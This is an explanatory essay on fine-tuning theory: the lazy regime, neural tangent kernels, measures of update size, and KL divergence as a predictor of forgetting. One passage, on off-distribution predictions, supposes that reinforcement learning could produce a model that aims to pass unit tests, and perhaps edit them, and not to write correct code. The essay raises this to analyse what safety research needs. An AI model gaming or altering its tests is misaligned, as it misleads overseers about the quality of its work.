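# Small parameter changes in fine-tuning and the predictability of post-training

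## The argument from small changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how signals combine in the network. Developers set these parameters in two stages, starting with pretraining, the longer stage, which takes a network with random parameters and trains it to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the pretrained model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent.

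Post-training often changes a model's parameters only slightly from their pretrained values. Some researchers therefore hope that simple mathematics might predict the effects of these small changes, even if nobody can predict what pretraining will produce. Such predictions would matter for safety as well as engineering, because developers use post-training to try to give a model its habits and whatever goals it has.

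### How the training works

Every stage relies on gradient descent. A developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The training program shifts all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, takes a new batch and repeats:

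θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Common optimisers, such as Adam, also rescale each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the steps are nonlinear, interact with one another and take place in a space with an enormous number of dimensions.

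A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. *alignment and control* (2025) describes it as having "no particular preference" for being helpful. Developers can change this in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example answers written by people or other models. In preference training, people or a stand-in model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the favoured kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, an automatic check such as a unit test scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

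Fine-tuning is any training that begins from an already trained model, called the starting model. The update is the difference between the starting model's parameters and the parameters at the end of fine-tuning. The starting model need not come straight from pretraining. For example, a developer may run RLVR on a model that has already been through SFT.

Pretraining and post-training both use gradient descent and differ little mechanically. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that every alignment technique in practical use "just looks like an existing deep learning technique with different data". So if post-training is easier to theorize about than pretraining, the reason has to lie in where training starts and how far it moves the parameters.

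### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Post-training moves the parameters only a little from the starting model.
2. When the move is little, a simple approximation built around the starting model describes what training does.
3. That approximation predicts behaviour, including behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

Researchers can therefore develop a theory of post-training sooner than a theory of pretraining, which starts from random parameters and must also build the network's features (the internal signals it uses to represent its input).

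The middle premise is appealing because a smooth curve looks like its tangent line close to any point. In a model with a single parameter, moving from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ changes the output f by roughly f′(θ₀)δ. The error of this estimate is at most ½Mδ², where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative between the two points. Halving the step halves the estimated change but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter, so the effect of a short enough step is always predictable from the slope at the start. If the same idea applied to a whole network, a researcher could use the starting model's gradients to compute how training on one example shifts the answer to some other question, in principle without running the training. Theorists use the term "lazy regime" for training in which this approximation remains accurate.

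How small δ must be for the approximation to hold depends on M, so we cannot tell from the size of δ alone whether it holds. An update that changes each parameter by a tenth of a percent might be small enough, or it might be far too large.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how poorly an update's size predicts its effect. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and a random update of the same size as the model's real post-training update. The real update had turned the base model into a working assistant. Adding the random update to that assistant cut its accuracy on a set of school-level maths problems from 64.5% to 11.9%. An update of this size can do great damage, so if real post-training is gentle, its direction must be part of the reason.

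Pretraining looks much less promising for a tangent-line theory. At a random start the network has no useful features, and Simon and colleagues note that linear approximations fail to capture how networks acquire them. Pretraining can also be sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a weight perturbation of size 10⁻⁵, applied partway through pretraining, had little effect on the loss on held-out text. But after 200 further steps, the perturbed and unperturbed models disagreed on 35.7% of their top next-token predictions and on 16.2% of benchmark answers. The checkpoint was chosen for its sensitivity, and the paper finds that such sensitivity occurs in particular windows that a score can identify, so pretraining isn't uniformly chaotic. The experiment also doesn't show that post-training lacks such windows.

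### Where the argument comes from

The intuition behind the opening premise is that a model learns most of what it needs for a task during pretraining. A model trained on many film reviews, for example, should need only a little fine-tuning to classify them as good or bad. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) try to formalise the idea that fine-tuning needs only a "small change". They prove that, under certain conditions, a very wide network that is already decent at a task has to adapt only mildly to solve it, and they test the idea on fourteen language tasks.

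A related view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) frames this in terms of how long a program must be to get strong performance out of a given model. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes the necessary program far shorter. Post-training also raised the open model SmolLM3's maths score from 58.4% to 82.8% and its instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%, though this may be partly because the post-training data included the training sets that go with both tests. Program length measures information, and a short program does not imply a short move through parameter space, so these results support the intuition about pretraining more than the premise about distance.

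Researchers have often gone from small parameter changes to a linear approximation without examining that step. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) observe that several earlier papers simply assumed the model would stay near its pretrained parameters and then applied the approximation. They instead add a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their pretrained values. This makes the assumption true by design for the models they train, and they acknowledge that the distance can be substantial without the penalty.

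Paul Christiano discussed a version of this idea in *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum, in terms that are easy to mistake for an endorsement. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops methods for analysing the inside of neural networks. He took the theory of the lazy regime as a reason to be wary of intuitions about "building up structure slowly". At a minimum, he said, researchers should make sure that their methods "work fine in the local linear regime", where the network in a sense contains everything from the outset and training changes the weights only slightly.

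This is advice about stress-testing alignment methods. A method that depends on catching a bad goal as it forms would fail in the linear regime, because training there only strengthens or weakens what the network already contains. Christiano did not say that real networks train this way. In the same answer, he said that practical training uses a lot of data relative to the network's width and benefits from many steps, so one still has to deal with "long optimization paths". He was also speaking of neural networks in general, so his comment is a good reason to study the linear case but not evidence that post-training falls under it.

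### What it would mean to have a theory

"Theorize" can mean at least three things here, and the argument gets much of its plausibility from sliding between them.

The least demanding kind of predictability is explanation after the fact. Malladi and colleagues ask, for instance, why fine-tuning a model with a hundred million parameters on a couple of dozen examples doesn't lead to overfitting, where the model memorises the examples and fails on new ones. A good answer would be real understanding, but explaining known results is easier than forecasting new ones. In *Quick paper review*, an Alignment Forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, the reviewer complains that the theory they champion has so far mainly served to "retrodict" what experimenters had already found. The reviewer grants one notable exception, rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, but doubts that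 the theory was necessary even there.

A stronger kind of theory predicts, before training starts, how well the model will do on new examples similar to its training data, such as new maths problems after training on maths problems. This would be valuable to developers because it would help them avoid failed runs.

An even stronger theory would predict off-distribution behaviour, which is what a model does on inputs unlike those in its fine-tuning data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on courteous answers to customers and then lets it manage a budget. The theory would predict how the model will manage the budget before it is given the task.

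Off-distribution predictions matter most for learning what goals or habits training instils. Suppose a model learns to program through RLVR, with unit tests as the check. The result might be a model that aims to write correct code or one that aims to make the tests pass. While the tests are thorough, both earn the same scores, so a theory could predict those scores perfectly without showing which model the company has. The two behave differently when the tests are weak or the model can edit them. In the same session, Christiano made the general point that a system that is "trying" to do something can perform well on the training distribution whatever it is trying to do, and that this gets easier the more capable the system is.

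Testing may miss worrying behaviour that is too rare to turn up in a sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's attempt to estimate from the learned algorithm itself how often a model would do something unacceptable, even when no sample has shown it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires a better understanding of how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and through it how the model generalises.

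The argument's last premise is therefore a strong one, and it goes beyond what the theorists themselves offer. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse averages over the training process. They compare this theory to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and they leave personality and goals to a "psychology" of models, the level farthest from their own. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also prove something narrower than the premise requires. They bound the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but only for outputs on the fine-tuning examples. A model could stay close to its approximation on those examples and drift away from it on a different kind of question, where its gradients may change faster.

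### The starting model

Even if all the premises hold, it is unclear how much they establish. An approximation built around the starting model depends on that model's outputs and gradients, which come from pretraining, and there is no theory of pretraining. Malladi and colleagues write in their introduction that current theory looks "too primitive" to explain fine-tuning, especially because fine-tuning begins from inherited parameters. To proceed, they assume that pretraining and the new task are so closely related that an infinitely wide pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. That may be reasonable for many tasks, but the assumption stands in for a theory of the starting model.

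Two starting models can give identical answers to every input and still generalise differently after identical fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive this exactly for diagonal linear networks, toy models with two layers of weights that multiply coordinate by coordinate. Changing the relative size of the two layers at the start of pretraining does not affect which function pretraining favours, but it changes the network's internal representation and therefore what the network later learns from fine-tuning. The setting is artificial, although the same initial choices also affected generalisation in the image classifiers and small transformers they tried. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), which studies a similar toy model, notes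 that much of the existing theory assumes a small, uninformative starting point, an assumption that fine-tuning does not meet.

Results from actual language models are consistent with this argument. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compares eighteen post-training runs on two base models, using up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Largely the same rarely solved problems improved across independent runs from the same base model. Between the two base models, the correlation in gains was only 0.25. Post-training thus looks quite repeatable from a given base model, but the pattern of gains is specific to that model. Signals available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem, explained just 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in gains for the two models. The gains of a single existing checkpoint from a different family were a better predictor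 than any combination of those signals.

A defender of the argument can reply that developers can measure the starting model without explaining it. An engineer can predict how far a beam will sag under a small load by measuring its stiffness, without a theory of steel. Similarly, a developer can compute a model's gradients and make predictions from them without explaining how they arose. This seems right for performance on similar data, where the developer knows which inputs to measure. Off-distribution behaviour is harder to predict, because someone first has to think of the input on which the model will misbehave. To go beyond a list of measured cases, a theory would need to include general claims about what pretraining left in the model. In the comments under *Quick paper review*, one participant argues that generalisation has to reflect structure common to the pretraining data and the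 fine-tuning task, along with the biases of the network and its training procedure. The participant bases this on the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out any learning method that works on all possible data.

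## Ways to measure the size of an update

The argument's first premise is that post-training changes the parameters only a little. Researchers measure the size of an update by how far the parameters move, how many of them change, how many independent directions the change has, or how much the model's outputs shift. An update can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so whether a claim about small updates holds can depend on the measure used.

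### Measuring the parameters

Write Δ for the update and Δᵢ for the change in parameter i. The Euclidean norm of the update is the straight-line distance between the two models:

‖Δ‖ = √(Σᵢ Δᵢ²)

For a single weight matrix, the L2 norm of the update Δ is called the Frobenius norm. The L2 norm grows with the number of parameters. If each of a billion parameters shifts by 0.00001, the norm is about 0.32. The relative norm ‖Δ‖/‖θ₀‖ divides by the norm of the starting parameters θ₀, so it can be used to compare models of different sizes.

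Update sparsity is the share of parameters whose stored value is the same before and after training. Computers store a limited number of digits, so rounding can erase a small update. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits, adding 0.001 to a parameter equal to 1 leaves it at 1. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead treats any change smaller than 10⁻⁶ as no change, so sparsity figures from different papers may not be comparable.

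Rank applies to the change in a weight matrix, which turns a list of input signals into a list of output signals. Singular value decomposition splits the change ΔW into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece adds the output pattern uᵢ to the extent that the input contains the pattern vᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The input patterns are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. The exact rank is the number of strengths, called singular values, that are not zero. A trace of noise is enough to make every singular value nonzero, so exact rank can be high even when a few directions do nearly all the work. Effective rank deals with this. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the top k directions carry the share

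(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and the effective rank at, say, 90% is the smallest k for which this share reaches 90%. The largest singular value also has a name of its own, the spectral norm.

The number of trained parameters is how many numbers the optimiser can change. Unlike the other measures, it describes the training setup, so a developer knows it before training starts. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), for example, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product usually still changes every entry of the matrix, and those changes can be large.

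An update that changes few entries can still have a higher rank than one that changes them all. For example, adding a small number ε to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix leaves 99.9% of the entries unchanged, but the update has full rank, and capturing 90% of its squared norm takes 900 directions. Adding ε to every entry instead changes the whole matrix, but the update has rank one.

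The all-ones update also shows how much an update's effect depends on the input. It adds ε times the sum of the input signals to every output. If the signals are all positive, their contributions add up, but if they sum to zero, the update does nothing, however large ε is. Testing the changed matrix only on inputs that sum to zero would therefore not reveal the change.

Norms also depend on how the function is parametrised, so a norm means little without the parametrisation. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, f(x) = a·b·x, where a = 100 and b = 0.01, so that f(x) = x. Adding 0.01 to b doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to a changes it by one part in 10,000, even though both updates have a norm of 0.01 and a relative norm of about 0.0001. Setting a = b = 1 gives exactly the same function, but now adding 0.01 to either parameter changes the output by 1%. Many real networks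 can be reparametrised in a similar way, because scaling up one layer and scaling down the next can leave the function unchanged.

### Measuring the outputs

KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing what the models do. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model assigns to an answer y, and p(y) the probability after fine-tuning. Then

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y)/p(y)]

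KL divergence is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Its value also depends on the order in which the models are compared. If fine-tuning shifts the odds between two answers from 50/50 to 90/10, the forward KL, KL(p₀‖p), is 0.51, while the reverse KL, KL(p‖p₀), is 0.37. Researchers usually average KL over a set of prompts, so the result for a given update depends on which prompts they use. In the all-ones example, KL is zero on zero-sum inputs and can be very large on others.

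For a small enough update, a standard formula links KL to the parameters:

KL(p₀‖p) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

Here F is the Fisher information, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. It is computed from the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes as each parameter changes. The i-th diagonal entry is the square of this rate for parameter i, averaged over prompts and answers sampled from the starting model. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the rates for two different parameters, which shows whether changes to the two reinforce or cancel each other. F therefore describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to movement in each direction.

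The formula has no first-order term because KL is zero when Δ is zero and is never negative. KL therefore has a minimum at Δ = 0, where its slope is zero and its curvature is F. Halving a small update cuts its KL to about a quarter. At this level of approximation, the forward and reverse KL are equal.

The two-parameter model shows what F adds. Suppose f(x) is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, and the average of x² over the inputs is also 1. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the diagonal entry of F is b² = 0.0001 for a and a² = 10,000 for b. A step of 0.01 in b then produces a KL of 0.5, while the same step in a produces a KL of 0.000000005, which is a hundred million times smaller. With a = b = 1, a step of 0.01 in either parameter produces a KL of 0.00005.

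F is hard to use at scale because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula is also local, meaning it holds only for small parameter changes, and the events researchers care about may involve larger ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest at which Su and Zhang (2026) had validated their local model in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*

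### Which measure predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared measures of update size by how well they predict catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. On each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) across many training settings. The RL reward depended only on success, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

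With RL, scores on the new task rose while scores on old tasks barely changed. SFT reached similar new-task scores, but only with a drop in old abilities, most sharply in maths. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry, so greater model size didn't help.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs to find out what determines forgetting than were practical with language models, so they used a small three-layer image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure, using about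 500 runs per training method, counting checkpoints saved partway. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure | R² in the toy task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in output probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
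| Fisher-weighted norm of the update | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the update | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute parameter changes | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Sparsity and rank cannot explain why some runs forget more than others, because both come out the same for all runs. The sparsity of RL updates came from bfloat16 rounding and vanished in a 32-bit format, with no change in performance. Every training method produced full-rank updates.

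In the language models, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which is lower than in the toy setting but still high for a single measure. Shenfeld and colleagues say that none of the alternatives tracked forgetting consistently in their experiments, but they give head-to-head figures only for the toy setting. It is therefore less clear how much worse norms predict forgetting in a language model.

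The Fisher-weighted norm did worse than one might expect from the formula above. One likely reason is that it used F computed on clothing, the old task, while KL was computed on the digits. The updates may also have been too large for a local approximation to be accurate. The paper does not separate these explanations.

The evidence for KL goes beyond correlation. The toy task is simple enough that Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the labels that solve it with the smallest KL from the starting model. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL did. In another run, a model trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The trade-off therefore depended on the output distribution the model ended up with, and the algorithm mattered only because it influenced that distribution.

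It would be unsurprising if KL on the *old* task predicted forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that if a model's predictions on an old task match the true probabilities before an update, the update raises its loss on that task by exactly the forward KL there. *TMS* (2026) proves that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2·KL) on those prompts. A KL of 0.005 on every prompt limits the change to ten percentage points, but the bound is useless once KL passes 0.5.

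Neither result covers Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL on the *new* task predicts performance losses on tasks that the fine-tuning data never touched. They chose the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before fine-tuning. They have no mechanism to explain the relationship, and they leave open whether it extends to the largest models. A developer can use KL to detect probable damage without old test data, but only after at least some fine-tuning, because it cannot be computed from the starting model alone.

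### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own latest answers (on-policy training) and usually also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods, covering every combination of on-policy or outside answers with or without wrong examples. Including wrong examples made little difference. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot little and stayed close to the original model in KL divergence, while those trained on outside answers behaved like SFT models.

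They also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one way 30% of the time and in a second way 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If training discards the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the rest, the model ends up using the first way 75% of the time and the second 25%. The reverse KL from the starting model is then −log 0.4, or 0.92. If the SFT examples instead always use the second way, the model can become just as accurate, but the reverse KL is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

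In general, let S be the set of correct answers, p₀(S) the starting model's chance of giving one, and q any distribution that contains only correct answers. Then

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖p₀(·|S)) − log p₀(S)

where p₀(·|S) is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the smallest possible KL comes from setting q equal to p₀(·|S). RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly aims at this filtered version of the current model and adjusts the network towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the process converges to the fully accurate model closest in KL to the starting one.

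Neural networks do not generally satisfy those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. The distinction hardly matters for small updates, but it can for large ones. For example, if training completely rules out an answer that the starting model sometimes gave, forward KL is infinite.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same explanation using Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. RL forgot less than SFT on all three of their training tasks, and removing its KL penalty mostly made no difference. SFT also forgot much less when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Their simulations suggest that RL does not always forget less. When they represented the model as a single bell curve,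 RL forgot slightly more than SFT. With two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, RL could move the second peak and leave the first alone, but it also began to forget when the new task was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a similar two-peak model, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero, even though the model could represent both.

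The effect of SFT also depends on the source of the answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. The Qwen model trained this way even beat the RL models on one hard science benchmark outside the training data.

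### Later tests

Some later theory, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes the link between KL and forgetting, but the evidence for it outside the original experiments is mixed. In tests on two small models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. RL produced lower KL and less forgetting than SFT on the same task, as predicted, but KL values did not transfer well between settings. Qwen trained by SFT on its own answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks, while Llama trained by RL on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing.

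In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models with seven and eight billion parameters new facts from documents. After training on synthetic news, KL correlated positively with declines in maths and instruction-following, with coefficients of 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical text, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation was calculated from a handful of fine-tuned models, so the negative values could be noise, but a relationship as tight as the one in the toy task should have been clearer.

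Other apparent counterexamples are easier to explain. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that an RL model kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL. However, they ran RL on top of the SFT model and measured KL on the old tasks, so their comparison differs from the one in *RL's Razor*. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose because the method is designed to give less weight to updates that have drifted further.

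Parameter norms carry some information, at least when the differences are extreme. Abdi and colleagues compared RL with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to every parameter, tests the resulting copies of the model and moves towards the noise that scored well. The two reached similar accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, 56.4% and 53.0%. The update from evolution strategies had a norm about a thousand times larger, and that model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell by roughly 10% from its best level, while the RL model's held steady. Within the RL run, KL showed no relation to forgetting, perhaps because the training included a KL penalty and the model forgot little. The forgetting test used one model and one old task.

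Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of more ordinary differences in norm in *Geometry Conflict*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a series of tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between update norm and forgetting. A measure of how well the directions of the task updates fit the accumulated changes in the model correlated somewhat more strongly with forgetting overall, at 0.59. Its advantage was clearest in the largest model, where the correlation was 0.86.

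The effect of an update also seems to depend on what the model learned in earlier training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, such as maths, coding and instruction-following, and little to those already present after pretraining. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 in three of their four models and 0.56 in the fourth. A developer can measure those earlier gains before fine-tuning begins, but not the new update's norm or KL.

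## The lazy regime and the neural tangent kernel

The tangent-line approximation, unlike norms and KL divergence, would let a researcher calculate an update before training begins. The derivation takes a few lines and shows which quantities must be small for the calculation to be accurate.

### The linearised model

Let f(x; θ) be one of the network's outputs on an input x. In a language model, this could be the logit of a particular next token, meaning the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how quickly the output changes as each parameter increases from its starting value. The tangent-line estimate of the output after fine-tuning is

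f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by its rate. The right-hand side is the linearised model, which is linear in the parameters but can depend on the input in a very complicated way, because the gradients do.

Any smooth network stays close to its linearised model for the first few small training steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines the lazy regime as one in which the two stay close until training stops.

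Now suppose that training takes one gradient step on a single example x′. The step changes the parameters by −ηg∇f(x′; θ₀), where g is the rate at which the loss rises with the output on x′. Putting this into the linearised model gives the change in the output on any other input x:

change in f(x) = −ηg·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced K under that name, often shortened to NTK. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Two inputs are similar under K if the same parameter changes move both outputs in the same direction. If K(x, x′) is zero, a small step on x′ leaves the output on x unchanged.

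For example, the two-parameter model f(x) = a·b·x has gradient (x, x) with respect to (a, b) at a = b = 1, so K(x, x′) = 2xx′. A small step that raises the output at x′ = 1 by 0.01 therefore raises it by about 0.03 at x = 3 and lowers it by about 0.01 at x = −1.

### Training as kernel regression

If the gradients stay fixed, the same rule applies at every step, and for some losses the whole of training has an exact solution. Take n training examples with targets y₁, …, yₙ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the linearised model's output after training for a time t in very small steps. In slightly rearranged form, it is

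fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the starting model's output on the input of interest, and y − f₀ is the list of its errors on the training examples. K is now the n × n table of kernel values between training examples, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them. I is the identity matrix. The factor I − e^(−ηKt) starts at zero and grows towards I as training removes the errors. Once training has run to the end, the formula becomes

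f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

This is kernel regression on the starting model's errors. The correction on a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The inverse K⁻¹ sets the weights so that near-duplicates don't count twice. Suppose the starting model's output is too low by 1 on each of two examples, and each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself. If their kernel value with each other is 0, each gets a weight of 1. If it is 0.9, each gets a weight of only about 0.53, because training that raises the output on one also raises it on the other by 90% as much.

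The formula also predicts the order in which a model learns. Training removes errors fastest along the patterns with the largest kernel eigenvalues. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108. Errors along the top pattern, which was almost constant across digits, should therefore shrink about 42 times as fast as errors along the next. They suggest this is why stopping training early can help, since the slowest patterns to learn are often noise.

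The corresponding update is θ − θ₀ = Σᵢ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), with weights c = K⁻¹(y − f₀). It is the smallest update, in Euclidean norm, that makes the linearised model fit the training data. So for a truly lazy network, a researcher could calculate even the update's size before training.

Language models normally train on cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct token) instead of squared error. The kernel still governs each step, but the closed-form solution no longer applies, so researchers have to solve the equations numerically. Lee and colleagues note that some logits keep growing indefinitely under this loss, and that the linear approximation can become much worse late in training. Adam also changes the effective kernel as training proceeds, because it rescales each parameter's step.

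### Where the approximation breaks down

The earlier model f(x) = a·b·x outputs 1 at x = 1 when a = b = 1. If we train it from there on x = 1 with a target of 1.1, the error is 0.1 and the kernel value is 2, so the linear solution adds 0.1/2 = 0.05 to each parameter. The true output is then 1.05² = 1.1025, which overshoots the target by 2.5% of the intended change. If the target is 4, the linear solution adds 1.5 to each parameter, and the true output is 2.5² = 6.25, which overshoots by 75% of the intended change.

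Gradient descent with small steps would not overshoot like this, because it recomputes the gradient at each step. It would stop at a = b = 2, having moved each parameter by 1 instead of the predicted 1.5, and the kernel value at x = 1 would have risen from 2 to 8.

Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion for squared loss. Training is lazy if

κ = (distance to the target) × (curvature) / (size of the gradient)²

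is much less than 1, where curvature means the size of the matrix of second derivatives. In the example the curvature is 1 and the squared gradient is 2, so κ is 0.05 for the target of 1.1 and 1.5 for the target of 4. The relative error here is exactly κ/2. They also prove a bound on the gap between the network and its linearised model that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a longer run needs a smaller κ for the same guarantee. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary, and training can sometimes be lazy when κ is large.

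The norm of the update does not appear in κ, and a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for laziness. A model that is exactly linear in its parameters equals its linearised model however far the parameters move. If f(θ) = sin(1000θ) and θ moves from 0 to just 0.003, the tangent line at 0 predicts an output of 3, but the true output is 0.14.

The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the parametrisation. If the goal is to double the output of a·b·x, starting from a = b = 1, the linear solution overshoots the intended change by 25%. Starting from a = 100 and b = 0.01, which gives the same function, κ is 0.0001 and the overshoot is about one part in a hundred million.

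*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) takes a very wide network whose kernel stays almost constant during training and passes its output through a nonlinear function. With the same starting parameters and the same parameter changes, the new network's kernel changes substantially. Inserting a narrow layer into the wide network also generally destroys its near-linearity. For a language model, it therefore matters which output a theory describes. Even if the logits were perfectly linear in the parameters, the probabilities would not be, because converting logits to probabilities is a nonlinear step.

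### When training is provably lazy

The best-known proof, by Jacot and colleagues, concerns networks with random starting weights and a particular scaling of each layer. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw, and it stays constant during training.

A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let the output be the sum of m neurons' signals, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by √m. With a million neurons, each has only about a thousandth of the influence it would have alone. To change the output by about 1, each weight needs to move by only about 0.001, because the effects of a million small moves add up. Liu and colleagues show that as the network widens, the size of the gradient stays roughly constant while the curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the second factor in κ shrinks toward zero.

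Although each parameter changes little, the Euclidean norm of the total change does not shrink as the network widens. A million changes of 0.001, for example, have a norm of 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that small parameter changes do not explain laziness, contrary to the common account. The model becomes nearly linear throughout a region of fixed radius, and training happens to end inside it.

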